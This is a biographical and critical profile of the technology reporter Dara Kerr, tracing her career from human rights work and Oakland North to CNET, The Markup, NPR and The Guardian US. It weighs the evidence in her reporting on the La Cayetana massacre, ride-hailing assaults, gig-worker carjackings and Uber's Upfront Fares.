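# Dara Kerr: A Technology Reporter's Career at CNET, The Markup, NPR and The Guardian US

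## Education, early work and posts held

Dara Kerr is an American journalist who covers technology in the United States for Guardian US, the American edition of the British newspaper The Guardian. According to Roush (2024), in *Guardian hires Kerr as a tech reporter* on the business journalism trade site Talking Biz News, she moved there in December 2024 from NPR, the US public radio network, after earlier jobs at the technology outlets The Markup and CNET. Much of her reporting concerns gig workers, whom companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash pay per ride or delivery through an app, usually without giving them employee status. Before becoming a journalist, she served in the Peace Corps in El Salvador and then spent several years with human rights organizations.

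### From human rights work to journalism school

Kerr comes from Colorado and lived in Latin America for several years, according to a note to NPR staff that Roush (2023) printed in *NPR hires Kerr to cover tech*. *Dara Kerr*, her author page at Guernica, a nonprofit online magazine of art and politics, lists three degrees, from New York University, Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs and the Graduate School of Journalism at the University of California, Berkeley. The page gives no years for the degrees and no subject for the first, which was presumably her bachelor's, since the other two are from graduate schools.

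When Kerr left her first reporting job, at Oakland North, her editors published *A fond farewell, and happy trails, to reporter Dara Kerr* (2011), which gives the fullest account of what she did between her degrees. According to the farewell, she was in the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer program, before earning a master's in international affairs at Columbia. She then worked for three human rights groups while living in New York City.

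Kerr wrote documentation for the Argentine Forensic Anthropology Team, which uncovers mass graves around the world. She helped investigate the murders of girls in Ciudad Juárez, the Mexican city across the border from El Paso, Texas, with Equality Now, a women's rights group. She was also a human rights researcher at Central American Legal Assistance, where she helped refugees seek asylum in the United States by documenting atrocities in the countries they had left. This last job looks most like reporting, because it meant finding out what had happened to particular people and recording it in a form that others could rely on.

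The only firm date from those years is 2005. Through her asylum work, Kerr met a survivor of a 1974 massacre at La Cayetana, a small town in El Salvador, and began looking for a way to go back and research it. She tried unsuccessfully to get a human rights grant, then met Lydia Chavez, a journalism professor at Berkeley, who told her to become a journalist and do the project as one. Chavez had written for The New York Times and in 2008 launched Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, as a university project, according to the Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists, which gave her a career award (SPJ NorCal, 2023).

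Kerr took the advice, and La Cayetana became her master's thesis at Berkeley and then an article in Guernica. She told Oakland North that changing professions had meant learning a new kind of writing. Her earlier work had aimed to document information, with little thought for whether anyone would enjoy reading it; "it's not storytelling, it's story gathering," she said. In her view, listening and knowing how to talk to everyone in a community carried over to journalism.

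### Oakland North and freelance work, to 2012

Oakland North is a local news site produced by students at the Berkeley journalism school. The school launched it and two sister sites in the fall of 2008, partly to teach basic reporting and partly to replace some of the local coverage that newspapers had cut. Kerr enrolled in the Oakland North course the first time the school offered it as an elective. Over about three years she was a student reporter twice, an intern for a summer and the site's bicycle blogger for a longer period. In 2010, after graduating, she became the site's first fellow, reporting and advising new students. She left on June 22, 2011.

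By then her byline was on hundreds of stories. She sat in court every day for hearings on Oakland's gang injunctions. She led the site's coverage of Proposition 8, the 2008 ballot measure that banned same-sex marriage in California, and of the verdict in the trial of Johannes Mehserle, the transit police officer who shot Oscar Grant at an Oakland train station. She also reported on the city's part in the campaign to legalize marijuana and on the swearing-in of Mayor Jean Quan, started a series of profiles of food truck operators, and helped launch the site's podcast. For her last official piece as a fellow, she looked into whether monsters live in Lake Merritt.

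Kerr recalled that in the early days she had to call people repeatedly for interviews because nobody had heard of the site. She got around Oakland by bicycle, which she thought suited a reporter better than walking or driving because a cyclist can cover routes nobody would walk and still go slowly enough to notice things. When she needed a story, she said, she would start riding and "inevitably" find one.

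Kerr arrived at Berkeley thinking of herself as someone who did big investigations, and found there that she also liked small local stories. In 2011 she said she hoped to keep doing both. She also thought a site like Oakland North should leave quick news to the newspapers and go deeper, and she usually called it a "news magazine." A decade later she held a job that divided the work in much the same way.

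Kerr then worked as a freelancer, in a loose sense of the word. Roush (2022), in *The Markup labor reporter Kerr departing for new opportunity*, described her as a former freelancer and gave two examples of her subjects: the civil war in El Salvador, and a shepherd in Oakland whose goats help prevent wildfires. Both subjects date back to her Berkeley years. The Salvadoran article grew out of her thesis and appeared before her fellowship ended, and Oakland North listed a shepherd in the Oakland hills among the people she had most enjoyed profiling. The pieces that clearly postdate the fellowship are two in Guernica: an interview of November 30, 2011 with U Win Htein, a senior aide to the Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi, and an article of February 28, 2012 on the Oakland police and the Occupy protests, which the magazine filed under commentary. According to Guernica, outlets that published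 her work also included The New York Times Magazine, The Wall Street Journal's website and CBS News.

### CNET

Kerr had risen to senior reporter at CNET, a technology news site, by the time she left. Her start date is unknown. Talking Biz News, The Markup and NPR all mention the job without dating it, so she could have started at any time between June 2011, when she left Oakland North, and the beginning of 2021, by which time another employer had hired her. The Guernica pieces do not narrow the range much, since a staff reporter can also write for a magazine.

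Accounts of Kerr's beat at CNET differ in emphasis. Talking Biz News described it as the on-demand economy and tech culture. The Markup, which hired her to write about labor, highlighted her coverage of the gig economy, including sexual assault in ride-hailing (booking a car and driver through an app), the companies' fights with government regulators and the lack of protection for workers. The editor who brought her to NPR, quoted by Roush, emphasized her range, listing Airbnb's regulatory battles, self-driving cars and lab-grown meat, as well as reporting trips to the Texas-Mexico border and the Brazilian Amazon. These accounts are compatible, since each employer emphasized the part of her CNET work closest to the job she was about to do. The gig economy was probably the core of the beat, because she went on to cover it full time.

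### The Markup, 2021 to January 2023

Kerr covered labor as an enterprise reporter at The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology companies and how their products affect people. Enterprise reporters develop original, longer stories instead of following the daily news. SXSW's *Dara Kerr*, a speaker page for the March 2022 festival in Austin, Texas, gives the same title and describes her beat as Silicon Valley employees, gig and warehouse workers, and the ways labor is changing.

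Kerr probably joined The Markup in January or February 2021, though her exact first day is not on record. The oldest story in her archive there, *Postmates Drivers Have Become Easy Prey for Scammers* (2021), is dated February 18, so she had started by then. The portrait of her on Talking Biz News is in a folder for January 2021, which suggests that the site reported her hiring that month, though a folder name alone is weak evidence. That timing fits with The Markup's *The Precarious Life of Working for an Algorithm* (2021), a May 1 newsletter that introduced a series launched "earlier this year" with Kerr as its reporter and listed the February story as her first contribution.

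The series, *Working for an Algorithm*, covered people who are in effect managed by software that assigns their tasks and sets their pay. Most of her work at the site appeared in it, including an investigation of carjackings and other attacks on Uber and Lyft drivers. Outside the series, she wrote about lobbying by large technology companies and the spread of anti-vaccine misinformation on Facebook.

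Roush reported on December 14, 2022 that she was leaving. The Markup puts the departure itself in January 2023.

### NPR and The Guardian US, from January 2023

Kerr started at NPR as a technology reporter on January 9, 2023. In a note to the newsroom that Roush published, Emily Kopp, then NPR's acting chief business editor, wrote that Kerr and her colleague Bobby Allyn would examine "the choices tech companies make and the influence they wield over our lives." Kerr stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area, near many of those companies, though NPR is headquartered in Washington.

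Kerr's beat at NPR was broader than her beat at The Markup. Lists of her stories kept by local stations that carry NPR's journalism show that she still covered gig work, among other subjects. KUOW's *Dara Kerr*, the list at a Seattle station, includes 2023 stories about DoorDash pay and a federal inquiry into ChatGPT. By the fall of 2024, MPR News' *Dara Kerr*, the equivalent page in Minnesota, included stories about Google's antitrust trial, internal TikTok documents and Elon Musk's prospects after the presidential election. She began covering artificial intelligence at this point as part of a general technology beat. The lists reflect events and editors' assignments as well as her own interests, so they don't show what she thinks of AI.

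Roush (2024), in *Tech reporter Kerr departs NPR*, reported on November 18 that Kerr had left for a new opportunity. That opportunity was a job at The Guardian, and Roush reported the hiring on December 12. He described her beat as technology in the United States and gave no starting day.

### Prizes and selections

Guernica credits Kerr with her only reported prize, the 2010 Goldman Prize for Excellence in International Reporting, and links it to her writing for the magazine. (The better-known Goldman Environmental Prize, for activists, is a different award.) But all three pieces on her Guernica author page came out after 2010. The earliest is her Salvadoran article, "Under the Volcano." Longform's *Under the Volcano* (2011), an entry on a site that recommended long nonfiction, dates the article to May 2011, and Oakland North wrote that June that Guernica had published it "this summer."

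Most likely, the prize honored the thesis and Guernica's short biography confused the thesis with the article. Kerr had graduated by the time she took up her fellowship in 2010, so the research existed in some form that year, and it would suit a prize for international reporting. But Guernica does not name the awarding body, and without that body's confirmation, the year of the prize and the exact work it honored remain uncertain.

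Longform, a site that recommends long articles, selected Kerr's "Under the Volcano" on May 23, 2011. Longreads, a similar site, later selected her investigation for The Markup into how slowly Uber responded to police after passengers attacked its drivers. These selections show that an editor elsewhere admired her work, but they do not involve a jury or a field of entries as a prize does.

The Excellence in Journalism Awards, which the Northern California chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gives each year, are the obvious regional contest for a reporter in Oakland. Dara Kerr is not on the winners lists for any year from 2017 (SPJ NorCal, *2017 Excellence in Journalism Award Winners*, 2017) to 2025 (SPJ NorCal, 2025). The Kerr on the 2018 list is Derek Kerr, a doctor and whistleblower whom the chapter honored for his work on open government. Winners from organizations that have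 employed her include Marta Franco of CNET en Español in 2018, Abrar Al-Heeti of CNET in 2021 and, in 2025, Dani Anguiano and Maanvi Singh of The Guardian and Ravenna Koenig of NPR. The lists name only winners, so they don't show whether Dara Kerr ever entered.

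## Reporting from the field, from El Salvador to CNET

Kerr's early reporting depended on going to places and talking to the people there. She had little choice with the 1974 massacre at La Cayetana, because almost nobody had written about it. Kerr heard about it from the survivor she met in 2005. She had spent the previous few years in El Salvador researching human rights abuses, but she had never heard of a massacre that early and could find no document that confirmed it. A friend who lived near the village asked some older residents, and they backed up the survivor's story.

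Kerr went to El Salvador to look for other survivors. In "Under the Volcano," the article that grew out of her thesis, Kerr (2011) describes arriving by bus knowing only one name, Pablo Anaya. The driver had never heard of La Cayetana, but a passenger a few rows back knew Anaya and told her to get off.

### The massacre at La Cayetana

The roughly 500 people of La Cayetana all worked for one landowner. In 1969 she began renting the land to a cotton farmer, who brought in outside workers, sprayed a pesticide that poisoned fish and livestock, and restricted what food residents could grow. Some residents, including Anaya, joined a clandestine guerrilla group, the Popular Liberation Force. In 1974 they cut down ten acres of cotton one night and, a few months later, burned fields of sugarcane. On November 26 five military detectives found copies of the guerrillas' magazine buried behind a house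 and arrested the suspect's brother. Hundreds of villagers surrounded the jeep, took the detectives' rifles and demanded the prisoner's release. The detectives left on foot, threatening to return within three days.

On November 29 a couple of hundred National Guard soldiers and police arrived in trucks. They surrounded the village, fired a mortar shell into the soccer field and dragged people out of their houses. Anaya, hiding behind a tree about 70 yards away, saw them kill three men. On the road outside the village, soldiers killed a 16-year-old boy, his father and Dolores Alfaro's husband. Alfaro was holding her husband when they fired the last shot. Alfaro, who was 79 when Kerr interviewed her, never fully recovered her sight after a soldier hit her with a rifle.

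The soldiers then marched 28 men to the highway. They left 14 there and held the other 14 for eight days, beating them and giving some electric shocks. Anaya's older brother came home with this second group and died a few days later, so the count of six dead probably leaves out a man who died from the abuse.

Kerr relied on two people's memories from more than 35 years earlier, but newspapers from the time support important parts of their accounts. The Ministry of Defense announced that a patrol had fought off an ambush and killed four attackers. Within days, however, authorities found six bodies in a creek bed about five miles away, and forensic workers found rifle and mortar shells in the soccer field. Anaya's candor also makes his account more credible, since he told Kerr about the sabotage and acknowledged that some of the victims belonged to the guerrillas.

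There is much less evidence about who gave the order. Congress rejected a request for an investigation, and the main newspapers stopped covering the massacre about a week after it happened. After the civil war, fires broke out in offices that had received the National Guard's records, probably including those on La Cayetana.

Kerr sought the military's view from General Juan Orlando Zepeda, a former vice minister of defense whom a United Nations commission had accused of helping to plan the murder of six Jesuit priests in 1989. She noted that he had no proven connection to La Cayetana. Zepeda insisted that the people the army arrested or killed were guerrillas, including those who had no rifle but supplied information, medicine or clothes. Anaya, who told her that some of the victims were in unions or church groups and some were in the Popular Liberation Force, disagreed with Zepeda mainly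 about what the army was entitled to do to them.

Kerr's largest claim is that La Cayetana was "the turning point when standard army procedure first became mass murder." *Ghosts of El Salvador* (Kerr, 2012), a longer version of the article, published through the University of California, supports this claim more clearly. It names three people who agreed that this was the first state-sponsored massacre in the run-up to the war: a lawyer at Tutela Legal, which documents wartime atrocities; the director of a museum that archives records of the war; and a researcher at the country's independent human rights commission. The qualification "in the run-up to the war" is important because the army had killed thousands of peasants after an uprising in 1932.

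The claim that La Cayetana was a "turning point" is harder to establish than the claim that it was the "first" massacre. Larger massacres followed, up to the killing of about 1,000 people at El Mozote in 1981, but that sequence alone doesn't show that the army killed more people later because it went unpunished for La Cayetana. Kerr's argument about American influence has a similar gap. The encirclement of the village resembled the "hammer and anvil" tactic that the US Army School of the Americas taught to Latin American officers, and several senior Salvadoran commanders had studied there. This makes the influence plausible, though Kerr acknowledged that nobody knows whether the US government was aware of the attack.

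The two versions also differ in some details. Soldiers sprayed Mace into the eyes of the 14 men they left at the highway in the first version, and acid in the second. Kerr attributes the same newspaper report about the bodies to El Diario de Hoy in one and to La Prensa Gráfica in the other. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but they matter more than they would for a well-documented event, because anyone who writes about La Cayetana now is likely to depend on Kerr.

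### Local stories in Oakland

Kerr's distinction between "story gathering" and storytelling helps explain how she wrote about the massacre. "Under the Volcano" includes the names, dates and weapons that a human rights report would need, but it opens with Alfaro and her husband walking home down the volcano with baskets full of coffee beans, an opening that such a report would not need.

She found through local reporting that the method also worked on lighter subjects. She told Oakland North that at Berkeley she had learned about herself "that not everything has to be so serious." She liked having a reason to meet people she otherwise never would have, such as tombstone engravers. One of her favorite subjects was a local utility's digester, a plant that turns food waste into energy. Staying in one city also let her see how stories turned out. She had reported on shops closing on Piedmont Avenue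 during the recession, and by the time she left in 2011 most of those storefronts had new tenants.

Kerr also led Oakland North's coverage of the Mehserle verdict, which included *An anarchist gives his take on Mehserle protest “freedom fighters”* (2010), though she may not have written that article herself. It centers on a 26-year-old from Salt Lake City who called the vandalism after the verdict "absolutely heroic" and denied a police allegation of attempted arson. The reporter compared his denial with the arrest report, noted that he now faced only two misdemeanor charges, and quoted the district attorney and a spokesman for the city attorney. According to police figures, only 19 of the 78 people arrested lived in Oakland.

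The story also had a weakness. It quoted an appeal for restraint from the Bay Area National Anarchists and described them simply as another anarchist group that took "a different stance." Several readers objected in the comments that the group was white separatist.

### CNET in the Amazon and on the Texas-Mexico border

At CNET, Kerr could again travel far for a single article. *The True People of the Amazon help save the world* (2018) is about how the Paiter-Surui, an Indigenous people of about 1,400 in western Brazil, use technology to fight illegal logging and mining. A repost of the feature has no byline, but its first-person account matches the Brazilian trip described in the NPR hiring note that Roush published, so Kerr almost certainly wrote it.

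Her main source was Almir Narayamoga Surui, a Surui chief who discovered Google Earth in an internet cafe in 2003 and saw logging in his people's territory that he hadn't known about. Four years later he went to California to propose a partnership to Rebecca Moore, the head of Google Earth. By 2018 Google was sending him satellite images every month. These images showed damage only after it had happened, so Google also supplied computing power to monitoring groups that analyzed images daily. Those groups could warn Indigenous groups about new clearings almost immediately.

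The Surui still have to check on the ground. They spent five years walking the territory to make their first maps, which they now update with satellite images and evidence from patrols. Kerr spent a night in the forest with a patrol of 28 people and heard trucks passing until morning. The next day she saw an improvised road that Almir attributed to loggers, a clearing with stumps where someone seemed to have camped, and an empty beer can, which the patrol took as a sign of intruders because the Surui ban alcohol there. She asked to see an illegal gold mine that Almir had shown her on his phone, but he said it was too dangerous.

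The trip gave her good evidence that outsiders were entering the territory and that the Surui were using the technology as they described. The feature could not show how much forest the technology had saved, because it did not compare clearing rates in the territory before and after the partnership, or with rates on similar land elsewhere. Its most recent figures cover the whole state of Rondônia, where deforestation was higher in July 2018 than in any of the previous ten years.

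Two of the people Kerr interviewed, Moore and Almir, also had a stake in the answer because they had built the partnership together. Kerr did include details that complicate their account. Some Surui told miners about mineral deposits in return for payment, and Almir said the authorities often ignored his reports, although federal police had once raided an illegal mine. The feature includes no reply to his complaint from the police or the government.

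Kerr traveled the length of the Texas-Mexico border to report on surveillance technology used throughout the region, according to the hiring note, which is the only source for this work.

### Sexual assault in ride-hailing

The dispute over background checks at Uber and Lyft involved both sexual assault and the companies' fights with regulators, two subjects that The Markup highlighted in Kerr's CNET work. CNET's *More than 120 Uber, Lyft drivers said to have sexually assaulted riders* (2018) describes the dispute, though it is not certain that Kerr wrote it. Both companies used a firm called Checkr, which searched seven years of criminal records. Some security experts considered this less thorough than fingerprint checks, which Uber and Lyft had long refused to do. At least four states had investigated how the companies screened drivers.

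CNET had reported on one of those states, Colorado, in 2017, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *Are rideshare companies doing enough to protect passengers from sexual assault* (2019), a law firm's blog post. State regulators had found 57 Uber drivers with criminal or traffic offenses, 12 of whom had felony convictions.

The same post summarizes CNET's reporting from October 2019, again without naming the writer. By then, at least 34 women had sued Lyft for failing to address sexual assault or harassment. Their lawyers told CNET that Lyft did not automatically report assaults to the police and usually resisted talking to them without a subpoena or court order. That fall, Lyft responded to the lawsuits by announcing new safety features in its app and mandatory driver training. A law firm has an interest in such cases, so the post is better evidence of what CNET reported than of whether the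 lawyers were right.

Testimony of this kind can establish that an assault happened, especially when police or medical records support it. When many women who don't know each other describe similar treatment by a company, their accounts are also evidence of how the company handles complaints. But testimony can't show how common assault is, because people who sue or agree to an interview are a small and unrepresentative share of those harmed. To calculate a rate, a reporter needs a reasonably complete count of assaults and the number of rides over the same period.

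The 2018 article cited a CNN search of police and court records that found 103 Uber drivers accused of assaulting or abusing passengers over four years. Uber replied that it had provided 2.4 billion US trips in that time, or about 23 million for each accused driver. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later disclosed 1,560 reports from 2018 alone of one type of assault, non-consensual touching of a sexual body part. The first figure counts drivers and the second counts reports, which are not proven assaults. Even so, the public records had clearly missed most of what passengers and drivers were telling the company.

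The companies' own figures also have limits, because they include only reported assaults and many victims never report. Uber said that assaults as a share of trips fell by 16% in 2018, but the same drop could occur if people became less willing to report. Lyft's first safety report listed more than 4,000 sexual assaults from 2017 to 2019. According to Fortune (2021), drivers made 38% of the reports in it, and Lyft did not disclose how many of the victims were passengers. Assaults can be rare per ride and still harm thousands of people, and Kerr's reporting is much stronger on what happened to some of them than on how often assaults happen.

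She returned to the subject at NPR in October 2023, when a panel of judges ruled that about 80 federal lawsuits against Uber could proceed together before trial, under Judge Charles Breyer in San Francisco. Her report, WNYC's *The sexual assault victims suing Uber notch a legal victory* (2023), opens with a lawyer for some of the women explaining that the cases would share discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand documents to the other. He believed that Uber's documents would show assault by drivers to be "a massive problem," giving the lawyers evidence of scale that their clients could not provide.

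Kerr (2023) also cited Uber's own data, which included 852 reports of rape. NPR later corrected the story to refer to the figures as "reported incidents" instead of "incidents."

Another of the women's lawyers told reporters that she expected the number of cases to reach the thousands. There were more than 1,600 by March 2025, when an appeals court kept them together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More than 1,600 sexual assault cases against Uber merged* (2025). By 2026 nearly 4,000 were pending, according to *Updates From the Consolidated MDL*, a page from the litigation services company Verus. This growth is weak evidence that assaults became more frequent, because joining the proceedings became easier and law firms were looking for clients.

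In the first verdicts, a jury in Arizona awarded one woman $8.5 million, and a plaintiff in North Carolina received $5,000. The Daily Journal's *Lyft sexual assault cases consolidated as Uber hit with $8.5M verdict* (2026) reported in February that the cases against Lyft would also proceed together.

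## Counting attacks on gig workers at The Markup

At The Markup, Kerr tried to count attacks on gig workers. Her reporting on sexual assault in ride-hailing had lacked a comparable count. By the spring of 2021, Wired and NBC had reported that ride-hail drivers were often victims in a nationwide surge of carjackings, but nobody knew how many had been carjacked. Police departments often grouped carjackings with other car thefts or violent crimes. Uber and the delivery company Grubhub told Wired that they tracked crimes against their drivers but wouldn't share the details.

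### Building the database

Kerr searched public records at five police departments and filed requests with about a dozen more, according to a July 2021 newsletter from The Markup. She read local news for mentions of carjackings, went through Reddit threads and GoFundMe campaigns, and asked community advocates to help her find victims. For later updates, she repeated this work by hand and also talked to drivers' lawyers. The first carjacking story is also listed on the author page of Maddy Varner, then a data journalist at The Markup, so she probably worked on it, but the newsletter credits Kerr with finding the cases.

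The Markup counted only cases in which someone stole, or tried to steal, a gig worker's car while the worker was on the job. *Gig Worker Carjackings* (2021), the public version of the data, cites news and police reports as its sources, so Reddit posts and fundraisers apparently served as leads rather than proof. Each row lists the place, date and company, whether the driver died, and the source of the confirmation. Another column shows whether the attacker had hailed the driver through the app, marked "yes," "no" or "unclear" based on the source's description. If a company said it had found no evidence that an incident happened on its platform, The Markup kept the case in the count and put an asterisk beside the company's name.

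Kerr published her first results on July 22, 2021. She had found 124 carjackings and attempted carjackings in about 18 months, and 11 drivers had died. In 75 cases the app had matched the driver with the attacker. Her update of July 28, 2022 raised the total to 361 cases since 2017, with 28 deaths and at least 182 app-matched cases. The app-matched share fell from 60% to 50%, but this is weak evidence that attackers used the apps less, because 182 is a minimum.

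The database has no column for injuries, so the case of Tommy Cross of Oklahoma City looks the same as one in which the driver handed over the keys unhurt. Cross was doing a few Lyft rides for his wife, who was trying to earn a bonus by 5 a.m., when his three passengers attacked him. He survived six gunshot wounds but lost the use of his right arm and could barely speak. His wife told Kerr that someone from Lyft called the next day and that she never heard from the company again. Lyft didn't comment on the case.

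### A false name and a gift card

The murder of Cherno Ceesay shows how little an attacker had to reveal. Ceesay, a 28-year-old immigrant from Gambia, drove for Uber near Seattle. On December 13, 2020, he accepted a ride in the suburb of Issaquah from an account in the name of "Stephanie Tylor." Two people planning to steal a car had made up the name, according to *Drammeh v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's order in his family's lawsuit. They gave a fake email address and paid with a prepaid gift card. They stabbed Ceesay to death in the failed carjacking.

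Uber checked the account by sending a code to the phone number and confirming that the payment method worked, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Drammeh v. Uber Technologies Inc* (2022), an earlier ruling in the case. But the phone was prepaid too, so neither check revealed a name. The app gave Ceesay only the username and the pickup location. In Latin America, Uber already required riders who wanted to pay anonymously to pass an extra identity check, called Social Connect, but it had no similar requirement in the United States.

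The apps gave carjackers other advantages. "It's like dial-a-carjack," Christopher Herrmann, a former crime analyst for the New York police, told Kerr for The Markup's *Dozens of Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Victims of Reported Carjackings* (2021). He said a carjacker could choose the place and time of day and be sure of getting a fairly nice car.

### The 24,000 figure

With her July 2022 update, Kerr also reported a much larger number from the Ceesay lawsuit. All 80,000 pages of discovery were under seal, but according to a court document, Uber drivers had reported 24,000 assaults or threats of assault by passengers from 2017 through 2020, which is about 16 a day. Uber confirmed the total.

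The figure counts alleged incidents, including assaults and threats in which nobody tried to take a car. It leaves out some attacks that belong in Kerr's database, such as a carjacking by a stranger on the street. In a later filing, which The Markup described in August 2022, the family's lawyers said the figure excluded sexual assaults on drivers and attacks by "guest riders," meaning passengers who weren't the account holder. The two counts overlap only partly, so comparing them can't show what share of attacks Kerr found.

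The lawsuit went on for years after Kerr's report. In September 2022 the district judge ruled for Uber, finding that it had no duty to protect Ceesay from his passengers. The judge accepted that Uber's incident reports might show it knew carjackings were rising, but saw no statistically significant link between anonymous accounts and carjackings. Kerr's database could not have shown such a link, because it doesn't record how attackers paid or whether they used false names.

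The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision in August 2024. In its second ruling in the case, *Drammeh v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2024), the court held by two votes to one that Uber owed drivers reasonable care in matching them with riders and that the attack was legally foreseeable. It also faulted the district judge for sealing documents without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Uber's appeal, according to *Amie Drammeh, et al v. Uber Technologies, Inc., et al*, a case page on the legal news site Law360. In January 2026 Uber and the family agreed to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Drammeh et al v. Uber Technologies Inc et al*, so no jury decided whether Uber had been negligent.

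### Uber's answers to the police

Kerr next looked at how Uber responded when police asked who had booked a ride. Her December 2022 investigation, *When Drivers Are Attacked, Uber Leaves Police Waiting for Help*, centers on two attacks in St. Louis. On March 25, 2021, two passengers who had booked under the name "Robert" took Brian Blagoue's phone, wallet and car at gunpoint on Peggy Court. Three weeks later, someone killed a Lyft driver, Elijah Newman, less than 50 feet away. Hours after Newman died, Uber gave the account information from Blagoue's case to police, who arrested a 17-year-old in less than a day. He pleaded not guilty and was awaiting trial when the article appeared.

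Blagoue believes that Newman would be alive if police had caught the carjackers sooner. The speed of the arrest makes this plausible, but Uber may not have caused the whole delay. Its spokesperson told Kerr that the request arrived eight days after the carjacking and didn't mention a carjacking. If so, Uber took about two weeks to answer. When Longreads recommended the article, it wrote that Uber had withheld the information for three weeks and left out the spokesperson's reply.

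Officials in six other cities also told Kerr that they had trouble getting timely information from Uber. Soha Malik, who had worked on the Uber team that handled police requests, alleged in a wrongful termination suit that managers told her to "give out as little information as possible." Uber reported disclosing data in about 56% of 5,367 US requests in 2021. Lyft's rate in 2020 was about 77% of 2,316 requests. These percentages measure compliance, not speed, and Uber said that it sometimes had no relevant data or that the incident hadn't involved Uber.

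Uber could also act quickly. In the Ceesay case, police contacted the company the day after the murder and arrested two suspects a day later. Uber told Kerr that it had answered most requests about a series of carjackings in Minneapolis within 24 hours. Her evidence is therefore stronger for inconsistent responses than for a deliberate policy of delay, though Malik's allegations, if true, would point to such a policy.

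### Testing the count

Kerr called her numbers "far from comprehensive," and local figures suggest that she was right. By December 2022 she had found 430 cases nationwide, 31 of them fatal. Prosecutors in Cuyahoga County, Ohio, which includes Cleveland, knew of 61 carjackings of gig workers in recent years. That equals a seventh of her national total, in a county with less than 1% of the country's population. Some of the 61 may be in her data, but most places had no such count.

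The database also can't be used to measure how risky the work is, because Kerr had no figures for drivers' trips or hours. The best comparison comes from Minneapolis, where police counted nearly 50 carjackings of Uber and Lyft drivers in about two and a half months of 2021. The city had recorded 457 carjackings and attempted carjackings in total so far that year. Even if no Uber or Lyft drivers had been carjacked before mid-August, they made up about a tenth of the victims, which is probably well above their share of motorists. But federal prosecutors later alleged that four young men had committed most of the attacks, so a few people can cause a large local increase.

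Trends are also hard to read. The first count averages about 7 cases a month, while Kerr found 92 cases in 2022 by late July, or about 13 a month. More crime probably explains part of the increase. In the 97 cities covered by the Council on Criminal Justice's *Carjacking Methodology* (2024), a research group's notes on police data, the carjacking rate rose by about half from 2020 to 2021 while other robberies fell. But the rate stayed level in 2022, so the general rise can't explain a near doubling. Attackers may have targeted gig workers more often, and Kerr probably got better at finding cases. Her update also included delivery workers, whereas the first story described the victims as ride-hail drivers.

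DoorDash disputed eight of the 361 cases in the update. Removing them would lower the total by about 2%, which is a much smaller problem than the cases Kerr never found.

### Company replies and effects

Uber and Lyft said safety was a priority and they were adding protections for drivers. Lyft called the crimes "by no means unique to rideshare." In The Markup's *More Than 50 U.S. Gig Workers Murdered on the Job*, an Uber spokesperson said the company was "not immune from society's challenges." Carjacking had risen generally, but the companies repeatedly declined to tell Kerr how many carjackings they had recorded. Together with the companies' data on how many trips drivers made, those figures could have shown whether drivers faced a higher risk.

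Kerr's data had its clearest effect on an April 2022 report by Gig Workers Rising, a worker advocacy group, about the murders of more than 50 gig workers over about five years. The report drew on her first 124 cases as well as news articles, police documents and court filings. Kerr then covered the report, and The Markup checked every incident in it.

Her article shows how hard it can be to establish that a victim was working. Lyft denied that three of the deaths had occurred on its platform. In one case, Georgia investigators found no evidence that the victim worked for Lyft. In another, according to a court affidavit, the victim had been driving for Lyft that night, but on someone else's account.

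On June 1, 2022, eight members of Congress wrote to Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Grubhub. The letter to Uber (Markey, Warren and Pressley, 2022) asked for five years of figures on deaths, assaults, robberies and stolen vehicles. It cited the Gig Workers Rising report, so Kerr's data reached Congress indirectly. Uber and Lyft referred the lawmakers to safety reports they had already published, and the other three companies provided no incident data, according to the Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Pressley, Markey, Warren Criticize App-Based Delivery Companies’ “Blatant Disregard” for Worker Safety* (2022).

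ACRE's *Murdered Behind the Wheel* (2023), a follow-up to the advocacy report, cited 431 carjackings from the larger database. It dated them from 2019 to 2022, although Kerr's count went back to 2017. It also argued that app work would rank among the top five sectors for workplace homicides. That ranking compares total deaths, not deaths per worker, so like Kerr's data, it does not account for the number of workers.

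Uber announced its most relevant safety change more than three months before Kerr's first carjacking story came out, so her stories did not prompt it. In *Launching New Rider Verification Feature To Enhance Safety on the Road*, posted on Uber's site on April 9, 2021, Everett (2021) announced that new riders using prepaid cards, gift cards or Venmo would have to upload an ID. Lyft introduced a similar rule in a few cities that June, also before her story. ID remains optional for most Uber riders, according to Uber's *Advancing trust and safety*, though the company may require it for anonymous payments or when it wants further verification.

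### Upfront Fares and other reporting

Kerr's reporting on driver pay dealt most directly with how software manages workers. In March 2022 she examined Upfront Fares, a system Uber was testing in 24 US cities. Uber had previously paid drivers by time and distance. Under the new system, an algorithm set the fare using "several factors," and drivers could see the fare and destination before accepting a trip. The Rideshare Guy, a blog for drivers, and Reuters had already reported the change. In The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022), Kerr added one driver's records and pressed Uber to explain how the fares were calculated.

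The driver, Sam Vance of Columbus, Ohio, gave Kerr screenshots of two trips. On the first, the passenger paid $30, of which Vance got $14 and Uber got $13. On the second, the passenger paid $22, of which Vance got $6 and Uber got $9. Uber took more than 40% of each fare, though it had long said that its average share was about 25%. Vance estimated that the old system would have paid him about $21 and $9, so he earned roughly a third less on each trip. He also said that another new feature, Trip Radar, offered the same ride to several drivers at once, so he had only a second or two to read the details.

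Two trips are too few to show what drivers earned on average. Uber said the trips weren't necessarily representative and that it had seen no effect on earnings in cities where the test had run for more than six months. It described the change as a rebalancing, with lower pay for long trips and higher pay for short ones. The company named some of the factors, including demand at the destination, but didn't say whether the list was complete.

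Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told Kerr that such an algorithm could learn the lowest fare a driver would accept. He added, "We don't have any evidence that Uber is doing this," but objected that secrecy made it impossible to check.

Other research supports the drivers' complaints about pay. Consumer Reports tested fares with a pool of drivers in Portland, Oregon, and found that Uber and Lyft took 43% to 49.5% of them. Columbia Business School researchers analyzed tens of thousands of trips and concluded that Uber's pricing had raised fares and cut drivers' pay, according to Newser's *After Debut of 'Upfront Pricing,' Uber Began Raking In Profits* (2025). Uber was preparing to expand this pricing to more US cities. Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025) still described the calculation as based on "several factors."

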